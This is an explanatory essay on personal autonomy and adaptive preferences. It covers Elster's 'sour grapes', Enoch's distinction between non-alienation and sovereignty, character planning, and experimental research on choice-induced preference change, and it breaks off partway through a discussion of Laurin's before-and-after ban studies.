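# Whether a person's goals are their own: adaptive preferences, diverted attention and the problem of defining autonomy

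## What it means for a goal to be a person's own

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by having goals that are one's own and living by them. Autonomy is central to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's liberalism, and people still appeal to it in arguments about medical consent, schooling, privacy and how far the state may protect adults from themselves. Kant meant something fairly specific by it, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy is broader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), a person can have or lack it in any part of life, whether or not that part raises a moral question.

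Autonomy also differs from freedom because it concerns whether people's wants are their own, not whether they can act on them. A prisoner's longing to see his daughter is clearly his own, even though he is not free to visit her.

Philosophers usually divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities needed for self-government, such as thinking rationally, controlling oneself and not being systematically self-deceived. Authenticity concerns whether a goal, preference or value is the agent's own. Someone can have either without the other. A cult member may skilfully run the group's accounts to serve aims that the leader drilled into him. A woman with advancing dementia may keep a genuine, lifelong wish to live by the sea but be unable to plan the move.

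Autonomy can also vary from one corner of a life to another. Smokers who cannot stop may govern themselves well in everything except cigarettes.

### Goals, urges, preferences

A *goal* is something a person aims at over time, such as finishing a half-marathon in October. An *urge* is a passing desire, such as a runner's wish to switch off her alarm at six and go back to sleep. She can feel it every morning without it becoming a goal. A *value* is something a person holds to be worth caring about, and it often underlies several goals. The runner might value staying healthy enough to keep up with her children. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, such as running above swimming. A *higher-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or act on, such as the runner's preference to be someone who likes early mornings.

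The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic form of a preference as "Agent A prefers X to Y". In conversation people leave out the Y, and the philosopher David Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that this causes real trouble. "She prefers running" could mean that she prefers it to swimming or to staying in bed. One of these preferences can change without the other, so to find out whether a preference has changed, and why, we have to ask what the alternative is.

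### An invented case

In an invented case, a nurse had wanted for years to study medicine. Then the bursary she was counting on closed, and the fees rose beyond what she could borrow. This bothered her for some months. She no longer wants to be a doctor, and she would turn the money down if a stranger offered to pay the fees.

The same nurse owned a cello and meant to play it in the evenings. Most evenings she watched a video feed on her phone until bedtime instead. She never decided to give up the cello, but after a year she no longer counted playing it among her goals.

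With medicine, an option closed and her ranking of the options shifted to match. This resembles what the social theorist Jon Elster called an adaptive preference, in which someone prefers one option to another because the first is available and the second is not. With the cello, no option closed. The instrument stood in the corner all year, but her attention went elsewhere. She is now fairly content in both matters. Nobody threatened her or lied to her, and she thinks clearly, so if anything is wrong here, it isn't a lack of competence.

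### Following one's commitments and having the last word

Enoch distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has autonomy as *non-alienation* to the extent that her life follows her deep commitments, and autonomy as *sovereignty* when she has the last word on a matter. Enoch acknowledges in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024) that Brudney and Lantos had made much the same distinction in medical ethics in 2011.

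Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates what makes a commitment deep by comparing two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Both may want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion. But the believer also wants to keep that desire and act on it, and she thinks of her faith as part of who she is, while the frightened patient would probably be glad to lose his fear. Enoch judges that forcing the transfusion on the believer is more serious, because it attacks something near the core of her self. He isn't sure whether forcing it would be permissible in either case.

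A person can have sovereignty over a choice that isn't central to his idea of himself. Enoch imagines a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. Salt is hardly central to the father's idea of himself, but once he has heard her reasons and still insists, the decision about his own dinner is his, and she overrides him by withholding the salt.

The two values conflict most plainly in another of Enoch's examples, that of a dieter. The man diets because he wants to stay alive, be around for the people he loves and finish his work. A fancy dessert arrives and he starts to give in. If he eats it, he has had the last word but acted against his commitments. If his son, who knows his weaknesses, takes the dessert away over his protests, the man's life runs closer to his commitments, but he has lost the last word. Whether the son made his father more or less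 autonomous depends on which value one means.

In the nudging paper Enoch adds that full autonomy requires a person's life to follow her commitments *because* she had the last word. Suppose a man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist, and the owner of his cafeteria puts the bacon below eye level to make him less likely to take it. He remains sovereign, since he can still reach down for it, and he stays true to his commitments by leaving it. But a good explanation of why he left it has to mention where the owner put it. Enoch compares the case to that of a skilled archer who, this time, hits the bullseye by a fluke. The requirement also bears on the cello example, because the way a designer arranges the feed can help explain how someone spends an evening even when every option stays open.

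The nurse has kept her sovereignty, at least in the plain sense that nobody overrules her when she refuses the fees or picks up the phone. Non-alienation is harder to judge. Her life fits her present commitments rather well but fits those she had a few years ago badly, and the value of living by one's commitments seems to depend on whether they are one's own. Enoch accepts that not just any deep commitment will do. So a commitment has to be authentic before living by it can count for much.

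### What depends on authenticity

Whether a preference is a person's own matters for consent. By consenting, people make permissible what would otherwise wrong them; the legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". Enoch argues that people need this power in order to be at least part-authors of their own lives. If that is why consent matters, then consent that rests on a preference the person cannot properly call her own lacks some of what gives consent its weight. Suppose the nurse gladly signs a contract that ties her to her ward for ten years, because she no longer wants anything else. Her consent still counts, and Enoch allows that consent may keep some of its force even where the value of autonomy is missing, partly because a general practice of honouring consent does so much good. But her agreement seems to justify the contract less fully than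 it would if her contentment had a different origin.

Authenticity may also affect whether getting what one wants makes one better off. On some theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies her preferences, and Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, asks whether satisfying adaptive preferences should count. Enoch thinks the answer depends on what preferences are. If they are like itches, their history is irrelevant, because an itch gives a reason to scratch whatever caused it. Their history looks more relevant if they are responses to reasons, but then, he argues, it is unclear why one should measure well-being by preferences rather than by whatever is actually good for people.

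He gives more weight to a different argument, that being the author of one's life is itself part of a good life. A choice adds less of that good when it comes from a preference that is not really the chooser's own. On this view, the nurse could be comfortable, even happy, and still lack some of that good.

Pettigrew points to a related puzzle about groups. Suppose a hospital surveys its nurses before deciding whether to pay for places at medical school, and the nurse reports no interest. If enough of her colleagues have adapted as she has, the hospital drops the scheme because of preferences that the lack of such a scheme produced. But disregarding her answer would be a strange way to respect her, and she might reasonably object.

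Adults can normally expect others not to interfere with their choices, largely because they are autonomous. Does that protection lapse when a choice rests on an inauthentic preference? Mill strongly condemned Mormon polygamy but held that the state should not forcibly intervene, because the women entered these marriages voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill should also have asked what conditions shaped the women's preferences, but he does not conclude that the state should break up the marriages. A woman who insists on her choice can appeal to her sovereignty, however her preference was formed, and interventions often fail or do harm. A deficit in autonomy might instead give the state a reason to widen people's options. For the nurse, that would suggest restoring the bursary without forcing her to study.

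### Why outside influence cannot settle the matter

A goal isn't inauthentic just because something outside the person produced it. Suppose the nurse first thought of medicine because an aunt was a surgeon, and took up the cello because her school had one to spare. If the school had had a spare trombone instead, she would have wanted to play that in the evenings. Her old goals were no more self-made than her new ones, and they aren't more authentic merely because they came first.

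Enoch observes that none of our preferences is wholly self-created, yet some are autonomous. Pettigrew adds that even the most privileged people choose from limited options and often come to value the available ones more than they otherwise would. If every preference shaped this way lost its protection from interference, hardly anyone's choices would be safe, which he says "sounds awful".

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, rejects two ways of distinguishing suspect preferences from healthy ones. The first says that suspect preferences have causes while healthy ones come from deliberate choice, but deliberate choices have causes too, unless deliberation somehow escapes the physical world. The second treats any preference formed unconsciously as suspect. This standard is too strict, because hunger and tiredness arise without anyone deciding to have them, so most desires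 to eat or sleep would be suspect.

Appealing to higher-order preferences does not solve the problem either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that upbringing and culture, which nobody fully controls, shape the values by which people judge their own desires. On the view it sets out, people can be autonomous without being the ultimate source of their values, so long as they can assess those values critically. That still leaves open which influences undermine the assessment.

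We therefore need a way to tell which influences undermine autonomy. Philosophers agree about some of the extremes, and their stock examples of influences that do are brainwashing and addiction. The line between those and an aunt's good example is "extremely elusive", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*. We can check any proposed test in at least one way. People tie moral responsibility and equal political standing to a basic level of autonomy that most adults are supposed to have, so a test that nearly everyone failed would be a poor test of that basic level, though it might still describe an ideal that few people reach. And since autonomy comes in degrees, a test need not give a yes or no answer about the nurse.

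The main proposals fall into three families. On an *endorsement test*, a goal is a person's own if they approve of it on reflection, or would. This idea owes most to Harry Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. On a *historical test*, a goal is a person's own if it came about in an acceptable way. On a *substantive test*, a goal is a person's own only if its content, or the options and relations behind it, meet some standard.

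## How preferences adapt to the options available

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks away calling them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable as a model of how people often devalue what they cannot get, and he called the resulting preferences adaptive. He had published most of the argument a year earlier in an essay also titled *Sour grapes*.

The fox wants the grapes, finds that he cannot have them, and is frustrated. His opinion of the grapes then falls until the frustration goes away. He doesn't decide to change his opinion; in Elster's phrase, it happens "behind my back". Elster likens the process to a drive and to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. The fox ends up not wanting the grapes, and he attributes this to their quality rather than to his inability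 to reach them.

Storytellers disagree about what changes in the fox. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, finds three versions. In one, the fox loses his taste for grapes. In another, he still likes ripe grapes but comes to believe that these ones are unripe. In a third, he reframes grapes as no food for a gentleman, without changing his view of how they taste. Bovens also describes a friend who flies from New York to Boston for work and is glad that she needn't take the train. A year after her company changes its policy, she finds the train quite nice. She may now believe that it is faster door to door, or have grown to like it, or have started to think about carbon footprints. Bovens suspects that people usually do a bit of each.

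Elster defines adaptive preferences more narrowly. Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he coveted. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he has misperceived his situation, which Elster calls rationalisation. If he decides that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted. The philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to Elster's book that this makes a fox with a false belief about the grapes a slightly awkward example of sour grapes.

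### Should wants guide policy if they follow possibilities?

Elster was arguing against utilitarianism, here meaning the view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. On this view, the fox loses nothing if he is denied grapes he thinks are sour. But he thinks they are sour only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Holton adds that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and the advice to satisfy people's wants would give a government no guidance.

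Elster works the problem through with the Industrial Revolution. Call life before industry *x*, the industrial society that people actually got *y*, and an industrial society with larger or more widely shared benefits *z*. Villagers in *x* have modest wants, and by those wants *x* is the best of the three. Industry then brings new wants along with new goods. By the new wants *z* is better than *y* and *y* better than *x*, so people would hate to go back, but they are also frustrated because they don't have *z*. Some invented numbers for total satisfaction fit his assumptions:

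| | *x* (before industry) | *y* (industry as it came) | *z* (industry with greater benefits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the old wants | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| By the new wants | 4 | 7 | 12 |

A utilitarian who works only with rankings can't say whether industrialisation was an improvement, because people preferred village life before it and factory life after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to conclude that it was a mistake, because villagers with village wants have a satisfaction of 10 and factory workers with factory wants have 7. Elster thinks adding up satisfaction can't always give the right answer. The workers are less satisfied, but they have stopped adjusting their wants to fit their lives, and he holds that a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction.

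He admits that some of the frustration might come from inflated expectations rather than higher aspirations, and that a utilitarian could fairly discount that part. To fill in the top row of the table, the villagers must also evaluate an industrial society before it exists. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin finds it puzzling to credit them with such a premonition.

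### The teenager who wanted to compose

Much of what people call adaptive preference is something else. Enoch imagines a teenager with some talent for music and philosophy. She would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She then learns she is nowhere near talented enough to compose great music, and she chooses philosophy.

Suppose a woman ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third as careers, then learns that she can't become a great composer. If she turns to philosophy but keeps the same ranking, her preference hasn't adapted. She has taken her second choice because she lost her first, like a fox who admits the grapes looked delicious and goes to find something else to eat. Her preference is adaptive only if she now prefers philosophy to composing, so that she would rather be a philosopher even if she could become a great composer, and if nothing prompted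 the change except the news that composing was closed to her.

A person can also seem to have adapted her preferences when she has only responded to an option's drawbacks. Suppose the would-be composer learns that composing would wreck her personal relationships. She may then give it up for a perfectly good reason, and she would still prefer composing if it didn't harm those relationships. Enoch concludes that clean cases of adaptation are harder to find than one might think, because obstacles often add drawbacks to an option without closing it. The nurse who gave up on medicine is a better candidate than the teenager. She would refuse a stranger's offer to pay the fees, so she didn't give up on medicine merely because it was too expensive.

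But she may instead have learned something, perhaps by watching how the doctors on her ward live. Elster proposes reversibility as a test for telling learning from adapting. A farm labourer might move to the city and come to prefer it. Moving him back to the farm will undo the preference if he has only got used to the city, but won't by itself undo it if he has learned what the city has to offer. The test is rough, as Elster knows, because addictions can be irreversible too.

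Some preferences rest on false beliefs that have nothing to do with adapting. Enoch's example is a low-paid Walmart employee who votes as he does because he believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity. The fox's belief is also false, but he formed it because the grapes were out of reach, which is no evidence that they are sour. Enoch therefore counts the fox as adapting, whereas Elster would classify a change of belief as wishful thinking.

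People can also become happier with their situation without changing which options they prefer. Some patients, for example, are more content with a lasting condition than they expected to be but would still rather not have it. People can also give up. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), discusses Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had used as an example of adaptive preferences. Vasanti thought that abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Breakey calls this resignation. Vasanti still preferred not to be abused, but she had stopped treating that preference as a reason for anyone to act.

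How we should interpret Mill's case of Mormon polygamy also depends on which alternative the woman has in mind. She may prefer becoming a man's third wife to staying unmarried in her community, which could be a sensible choice between bad options. If she prefers it to life in a more equal society, adaptation becomes a much more plausible explanation, unless her preference only reflects how hard it would be to leave.

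### Why choices do not reveal adaptation

Economists often work with *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people choose. This method can't detect adaptation. Suppose two teenagers have both learned that they will never be great composers. One still ranks composing above philosophy, while the other has come to rank philosophy higher. Both apply to study philosophy and turn down law school. They differ only over an option that neither of them has, so they make the same choices among the options they do have.

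Asking the two teenagers whether they want to be philosophers won't help, since both will say yes. The right question is whether they would compose if they could, but answering it requires a judgement about an imaginary situation, and the adapted teenager has every motive to give the comfortable answer.

Actually making the option available seems like a better test, but it can also fail. If adaptation is reversible, the offer may undo the adaptation it was meant to detect. Breakey describes people who scorn a job or a lover they can't have and drop the scorn as soon as the chance comes up. Suppose the adapted teenager woke up with a great musical gift and started composing that afternoon. We would know what she prefers now, but still not what she preferred the day before.

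Elster suggests two indirect signs of whether a person's preferences are autonomous. First, people who want things beyond their reach probably don't, in general, fit their wants to what they can get. Second, he tentatively proposes that autonomous preferences never reverse when the options change. A person may start or stop being indifferent between two things, but if she strictly prefers *x* to *y* under one set of options, she shouldn't strictly prefer *y* to *x* under another. In his example of a reversal, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than free, and rather be free than a prisoner.

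Mongin noticed that the two signs conflict in Elster's main example. The factory workers want *z*, which they can't have, so by the first sign their wants are free of adaptation. But they have also reversed the villagers' ranking of *x* and *y*, so they fail the second. The second sign also seems too strict, since someone who tries a new way of life and learns from it may have good reasons to reverse an old ranking.

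### Changing one's wants on purpose

Elster objects to only some ways of fitting wants to circumstances. He accepts what he calls *character planning*, in which someone notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want different things. His models for this are the Stoics and the Buddhists. The man who missed his promotion would be planning his character if he rearranged his life to enjoy the leisure that a less prestigious job allows. Elster thinks people who adapt usually disparage what they can't have, as when a man in a less than perfect marriage dwells on the faults of the women who turned him down. Someone planning his character would usually learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him. Adapting also tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require. A planner can stop where he likes, and may keep a few wants slightly beyond his means because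 he would be bored without them.

Elster thinks a person can deliberately teach himself to want only what he can get without becoming less autonomous, because the wants he satisfies are his own. Such planning can also make him better off. Isaiah Berlin had argued that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, one could make people free by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees that conditioning, unlike planning, leaves people no freer, and he says the same of adaptation.

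Elster's approval of choosing one's own character has limits. He grants that a person could be addicted to willpower, in which case the wish to reshape himself wouldn't be autonomous either. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he says that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about the idea, and that there is "hubris" in supposing one can master one's soul. Some states can't be reached by trying, such as the naturalness Stendhal wanted.

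If planning is fine and adapting is not, some difference between them must explain why. Overshooting cannot be that difference, because adaptation tends to involve it but doesn't always. Colburn finds three possible explanations in Elster's text and rejects them all.

Elster sometimes says that adaptation is purely causal, whereas people plan their characters by conscious strategy. At other times he says only that adaptation, unlike planning, is unconscious. Colburn rejects both distinctions because planning also has causes and many harmless wants form unconsciously. He rejects the two general tests for suspect preferences for the same reasons.

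Elster's remaining way of distinguishing adaptation from character planning looks more plausible, but Colburn offers counterexamples in both directions. Elster says that drives shape a person's preferences in adaptation, while her meta-preferences (also called higher-order preferences) shape them in character planning. In one counterexample, which comes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a higher-order preference not to have such disobedient wants, and without noticing it she suppresses her reluctance. Elster's distinction would make this character planning, because a higher-order preference shaped what she wants. It looks much more like adaptation, especially if she acquired her ideal of obedience because her society had no place for an independent-minded woman. In Colburn's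 other case, a person who is always ravenous consciously cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. Her hunger is plainly a drive and it shapes her preferences, yet she is clearly planning.

Combining the criteria, so that planning has to be conscious and serve a higher-order preference, would deal with the wife who suppresses her reluctance unawares, but not with a wife who knowingly works at her obedience every day and got the ideal in the same way. Breakey doubts that there is a sharp line between adaptation and planning. People who burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up fall between the fox and the Stoic with a daily regimen, and they are shaping their own ends to some degree. Colburn's own answer is that adaptation, unlike planning, works only as long as the person doesn't know about it.

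### Autonomy as what is left over

Colburn's deeper complaint is that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want. He can only list mechanisms that produce non-autonomous ones, and he isn't confident that every want produced in some other way is autonomous. In the book he settles for treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever remains after we remove the desires those mechanisms produce.

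Colburn points out that this definition is circular. Adaptation is on the list of bad mechanisms because it undermines autonomy, but the definition of autonomy is whatever remains once we take away the products of adaptation and the other mechanisms on the list. Someone who doubts that anything is wrong with the nurse's contentment therefore gets no help from the definition.

The circularity matters mainly because people disagree about the list. If they agreed, we could look for what clear cases such as hypnosis have in common, and Colburn allows that this might produce a proper definition. But adaptation isn't a clear case. Elster wants to keep character planning, which closely resembles adaptation, off the list, and he can't justify that without the definition he lacks.

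### Two other ways to draw the line

Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that the difference lies in the preferences people end up with, which are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. As Colburn summarises the idea, someone with sour grapes changes his ranking of particular things without rethinking what makes things of that kind desirable, while a planner can revise his reasons as well. If the man without the promotion says that the top job isn't worth having but still believes that pay and responsibility make a job good, his ranking clashes with his own standards. The clash disappears if he has also come to care more about free time.

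*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens and examines when a person may revise the standards themselves. A buyer with a long commute cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than about its elegant interior. If he can't get the efficient car, he can reasonably buy the elegant one. But if he then decides that fuel efficiency matters less, he has made a mistake, because his commute is as long as before. Requiring only coherence would not rule out this mistake, since a person who revises his standards to fit his new ranking can be perfectly consistent. According to Colburn, the philosopher David Zimmerman similarly objects that Bovens overlooks some kinds of adaptation because he focuses on the content of preferences.

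Zimmerman's own concern is responsibility. We don't usually hold people responsible for acting on preferences that someone else gave them by hypnosis or conditioning, but we usually do when they built their characters themselves. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that who produced a preference doesn't settle whether the person is responsible for acting on it, because people who adapt have changed their own preferences and may still lack autonomy of will. He also raises a problem for character planning. A person with very few options may consciously try to eliminate every desire that makes her unhappy, which he calls *self-abnegation*. For example, a prisoner serving life might train herself every day to want nothing outside her cell. She does this deliberately, knowingly and because of a higher-order preference, so she passes all three of Elster's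 tests, yet her case seems harder to accept than the Stoics' was for Elster.

### The case for adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that adapting one's preferences to the available options is often rational. As Breakey describes Bruckner's test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could "autonomously" keep it. Breakey thinks that many adaptive preferences would pass, because most people want to be happy and longing for the impossible makes them miserable. The fox's belief that the grapes are sour wouldn't survive the same scrutiny, because once he saw that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them, he would have no reason to go on believing it.

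Breakey adds an argument from the Stoics and Epicureans. People who want things that only others can grant put themselves in those people's power, so giving up such wants can increase their control over their own lives. This is partly true, but it's an uncomfortable argument to offer someone whose boss has that control. Bovens warns that people who are good at coping may lose the courage to change anything. For example, a grossly underpaid worker can develop simple tastes when he should be asking for a raise.

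Enoch agrees that adapting can be very useful, and for some people living under oppression a means of survival, but he still finds something irrational in it. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to acquire the belief if you can, but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, the pain of longing to compose gives the teenager a reason to get rid of the longing, but doesn't show that composing is any less worth doing. Enoch notes that philosophers dispute whether reasons of this sort are always the wrong kind. He also denies that they settle whether a preference is autonomous, because a preference formed for a bad reason can be just as much a person's own as one formed for a good reason.

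The distinction between a reason to stop wanting something and a reason to think it worthless helps answer Elster's original question about policy. Breakey argues that adaptive preferences deserve respect when people decide what may happen to themselves, but are a poor basis for distributing opportunities to others. The nurse may have been wise to stop wanting to be a doctor once she couldn't afford it, but her lack of interest is no reason to deny the bursary to next year's nurses, who could still want it.

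## What experiments show about adapting preferences

Elster argued mostly from fables and imagined cases. Psychologists have tested parts of the idea since the 1950s, usually as part of research on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. They often ask people to rate an option, say how they feel about a rule, or predict how happy something would make them, and seldom measure how people rank their options. Ratings, feelings and predictions can all change while the ranking stays the same.

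### Choosing between a toaster and a lamp

The best-known method goes back to Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked 225 female students to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He told each student that she could have one of two products as payment, and that he had picked the pair at random. In fact he paired a product she had rated fairly high with one she had rated either almost as high or two to three points lower. After she chose, he boxed her product. She later rated all eight again, with the products out of sight. Brehm then explained the experiment and told her that she wouldn't get the product.

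Brehm expected students to feel uncomfortable about giving up a product nearly as good as the one they chose, and to ease the discomfort by thinking better of the chosen product and worse of the rejected one. His results roughly matched this. When the two products had been close, ratings of the chosen one rose by 0.26 points and ratings of the rejected one fell by 0.66, so the gap widened by 0.92. When the products had been further apart, the gap widened by 0.62, but the difference between 0.92 and 0.62 could have been due to chance. Among students who also read made-up research reports on both products, the gap widened by 0.79 when the products had been close and by 0.11 when they had been further apart, a statistically significant difference. Brehm told another 30 students that they would get a particular product as a gift, without any choice, and on average they liked it no more than before,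 so believing they owned a product didn't seem to explain the change.

Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, so everyone in his main analysis had ranked her chosen product higher from the start. Even at face value, then, the experiment appears to show a preference getting stronger, while an adaptive preference in the sense used here usually involves a ranking that reverses, as the fox's did.

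### How a preference can seem to change

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) raised the more basic problem that ratings could spread apart in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. A first rating is only a rough measure of how much someone likes a thing, and her choice gives more information about what she liked all along. Researchers who sort people by what they chose are therefore also sorting them by how much they already liked each thing.

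Suppose 100 students each rate a toaster 6 and a lamp 5, but these ratings are slightly off. Three quarters of the students like the toaster more than they reported and the lamp less. The rest actually like the lamp better. Each student chooses the item she likes better, then rates both again, this time accurately.

| | Toaster | Lamp | Toaster's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating, all 100 students | 6 | 5 | 1 |
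| Real liking, the 75 who choose the toaster | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Real liking, the 25 who choose the lamp | 4.5 | 6.5 | −2 |

If we follow Brehm and leave out the 25 students who chose the lower-rated lamp, we are left with 75 who rated the toaster one point above the lamp before their choice and two points above it afterwards, although nobody's liking changed. Including the 25 makes the error larger. They rated the lamp one point below the toaster before choosing it and two points above it afterwards, a shift of three points. The average shift toward the chosen item is therefore 1.5 points across all 100 students, compared with 1 point for the 75 alone.

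Several details that seem to support Brehm's reading fit this one equally well. He reported that the 48 students he left out had, if anything, also shifted in the direction he predicted, as the lamp-choosers do in the example. He corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle, but he estimated that drift from products that weren't part of any choice, so his correction doesn't account for what a choice reveals about a person's preferences. The gift group doesn't settle the matter either, because we learn nothing about how much someone likes toasters by giving her one, so we have no reason to expect her rating to change.

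Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, compare the simplest version of the mistake to the Monty Hall problem. In that puzzle, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and most people overlook the information in his choice of door. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* argues that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof doesn't hold in general. But the method still has a problem even if the artefact appears only sometimes, because a researcher who sees the ratings spread apart can't tell whether the artefact caused it.

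One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. In the example, the students in this group who later pick the toaster would already show the wider gap in their second rating. There would be evidence that choosing changed something only if the gap widened more among students who made their choice after the first rating and before the second. When Chen and Risen controlled for the artefact, they found little or no such evidence.

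Most later studies using corrected methods have found that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that journals' reluctance to publish null results explained it. The effect is moderate and seems to be real, though the studies were small, averaging about 51 people each.

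*Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment (one whose plan was fixed in advance) on risky decisions with real incentives. It found no support for the idea that merely choosing something makes people prefer it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also found no effect when participants compared the items directly. So choosing something probably does make people rate it more highly, but it's less clear how often that affects what they would choose next.

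### Failing at a test

Brehm's students chose to give up the lamp, whereas the fox in the fable tried to get the grapes and failed. To reproduce that kind of failure, Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In five of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received randomly assigned feedback. In the other, the feedback concerned their academic performance.

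In Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers describe telling half of the participants that they had scored in the bottom 20 percent on the practice round and the other half that they had scored in the top 20 percent. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they scored in the top 10 percent on the real test. Those told they had done badly predicted less happiness, pride and gratitude, and were more inclined to say that the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. When the researchers then gave everyone a top score, both groups were equally happy.

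This is the closest an experiment has come to the fable of the fox and the grapes. It has an advantage over the fable, because the participants got to experience the success they had played down. They were happier than they had predicted, so their low predictions were mistaken. They also stopped playing down success as soon as they achieved it, which fits Elster's idea that adaptation, unlike learning, tends to reverse when the option becomes available again.

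But the experiments measured predicted feelings, and participants could expect less happiness from a top score without preferring anything else to it. Presumably nearly all of those who got bad feedback would still rather have done well than badly, like the fox who likes grapes but thinks these are unripe. Some of them may not have been protecting themselves. Someone who has just heard that she is in the bottom fifth could reasonably suspect that a later top score would be a fluke, and so wrongly expect to enjoy it less. The researchers' evidence for self-protection is that participants played down the importance of the test, which helped to explain statistically why they predicted less happiness.

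Unlike the fox, people with a strong motive to achieve went on predicting, correctly, that a big improvement would delight them. In an interview in *Why do we give up so easily?* (Folkestad, 2017), Sjåstad said that devaluing a goal is useful only if the goal is out of reach, because then people can put their effort into something else. Someone who gives up after one attempt may be wrong about whether the goal is out of reach, as well as about how much they would enjoy reaching it.

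### When people resist instead

People sometimes want something more because they can't have it. Brehm went on to develop the theory of *reactance*, according to which people who lose a freedom want it back and value it more. In one of his later experiments, participants found a record much more desirable after learning that they couldn't pick it as a gift.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that how people respond to losing a freedom depends on whether they think the loss is certain. They first had 76 undergraduates read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more, another read that a law would definitely come into effect, and the rest read that it would probably pass but that officials still had to vote. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain felt better about lower limits,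 and those who thought it might still fail felt worse, although this second difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who rarely drove hardly reacted, so the whole pattern came from those who drove a lot, among whom the standardised effects were 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the uncertain one.

This result could also arise without any adapting, because people might infer that a law that has already passed faced little opposition and is therefore a good one. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 258 Americans, about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half of them read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India, with the same details about how likely it was. If people were only inferring that the law was good, the country shouldn't have mattered. But Americans who read that a ban was certain at home cared less about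 using a phone at the wheel than those who read that one was certain in India. When the ban at home was only likely, they cared more, even if officials had just a small chance of blocking it.

The second experiment is also more useful for understanding adaptive preferences, because participants reported how important the forbidden activity was to them, while those in the first reported only what they thought of the rule. Neither experiment included a ranking task, and the second had only about 32 people in each of its eight groups.

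If the finding holds up, the nurse who gave up on medicine should have wanted to be a doctor more than ever while the hospital was still reviewing her bursary. Her interest should have started to fade once she was sure the money was gone, even if her real chances were much the same as during the review.

In two studies reported in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) found that people adjusted how desirable a future political outcome seemed to match how likely it was, before anything was settled. This is hard to reconcile with people resisting a ban that is very likely but not certain. Attention may explain part of the difference. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people responded positively to restrictive policies when nobody had drawn their attention to the restriction,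 or when they were too mentally busy to dwell on it.

### Before and after a ban

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying people just before and just after three changes they knew were coming. Laurin's theory was that a change feels more inescapable once it has happened.

The first study was about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 residents answered the day before the ban and 50 answered the following week. The later group liked the ban more. But the two groups were small and made up of different people, and Laurin had recruited them through Facebook, so the study is weak evidence.

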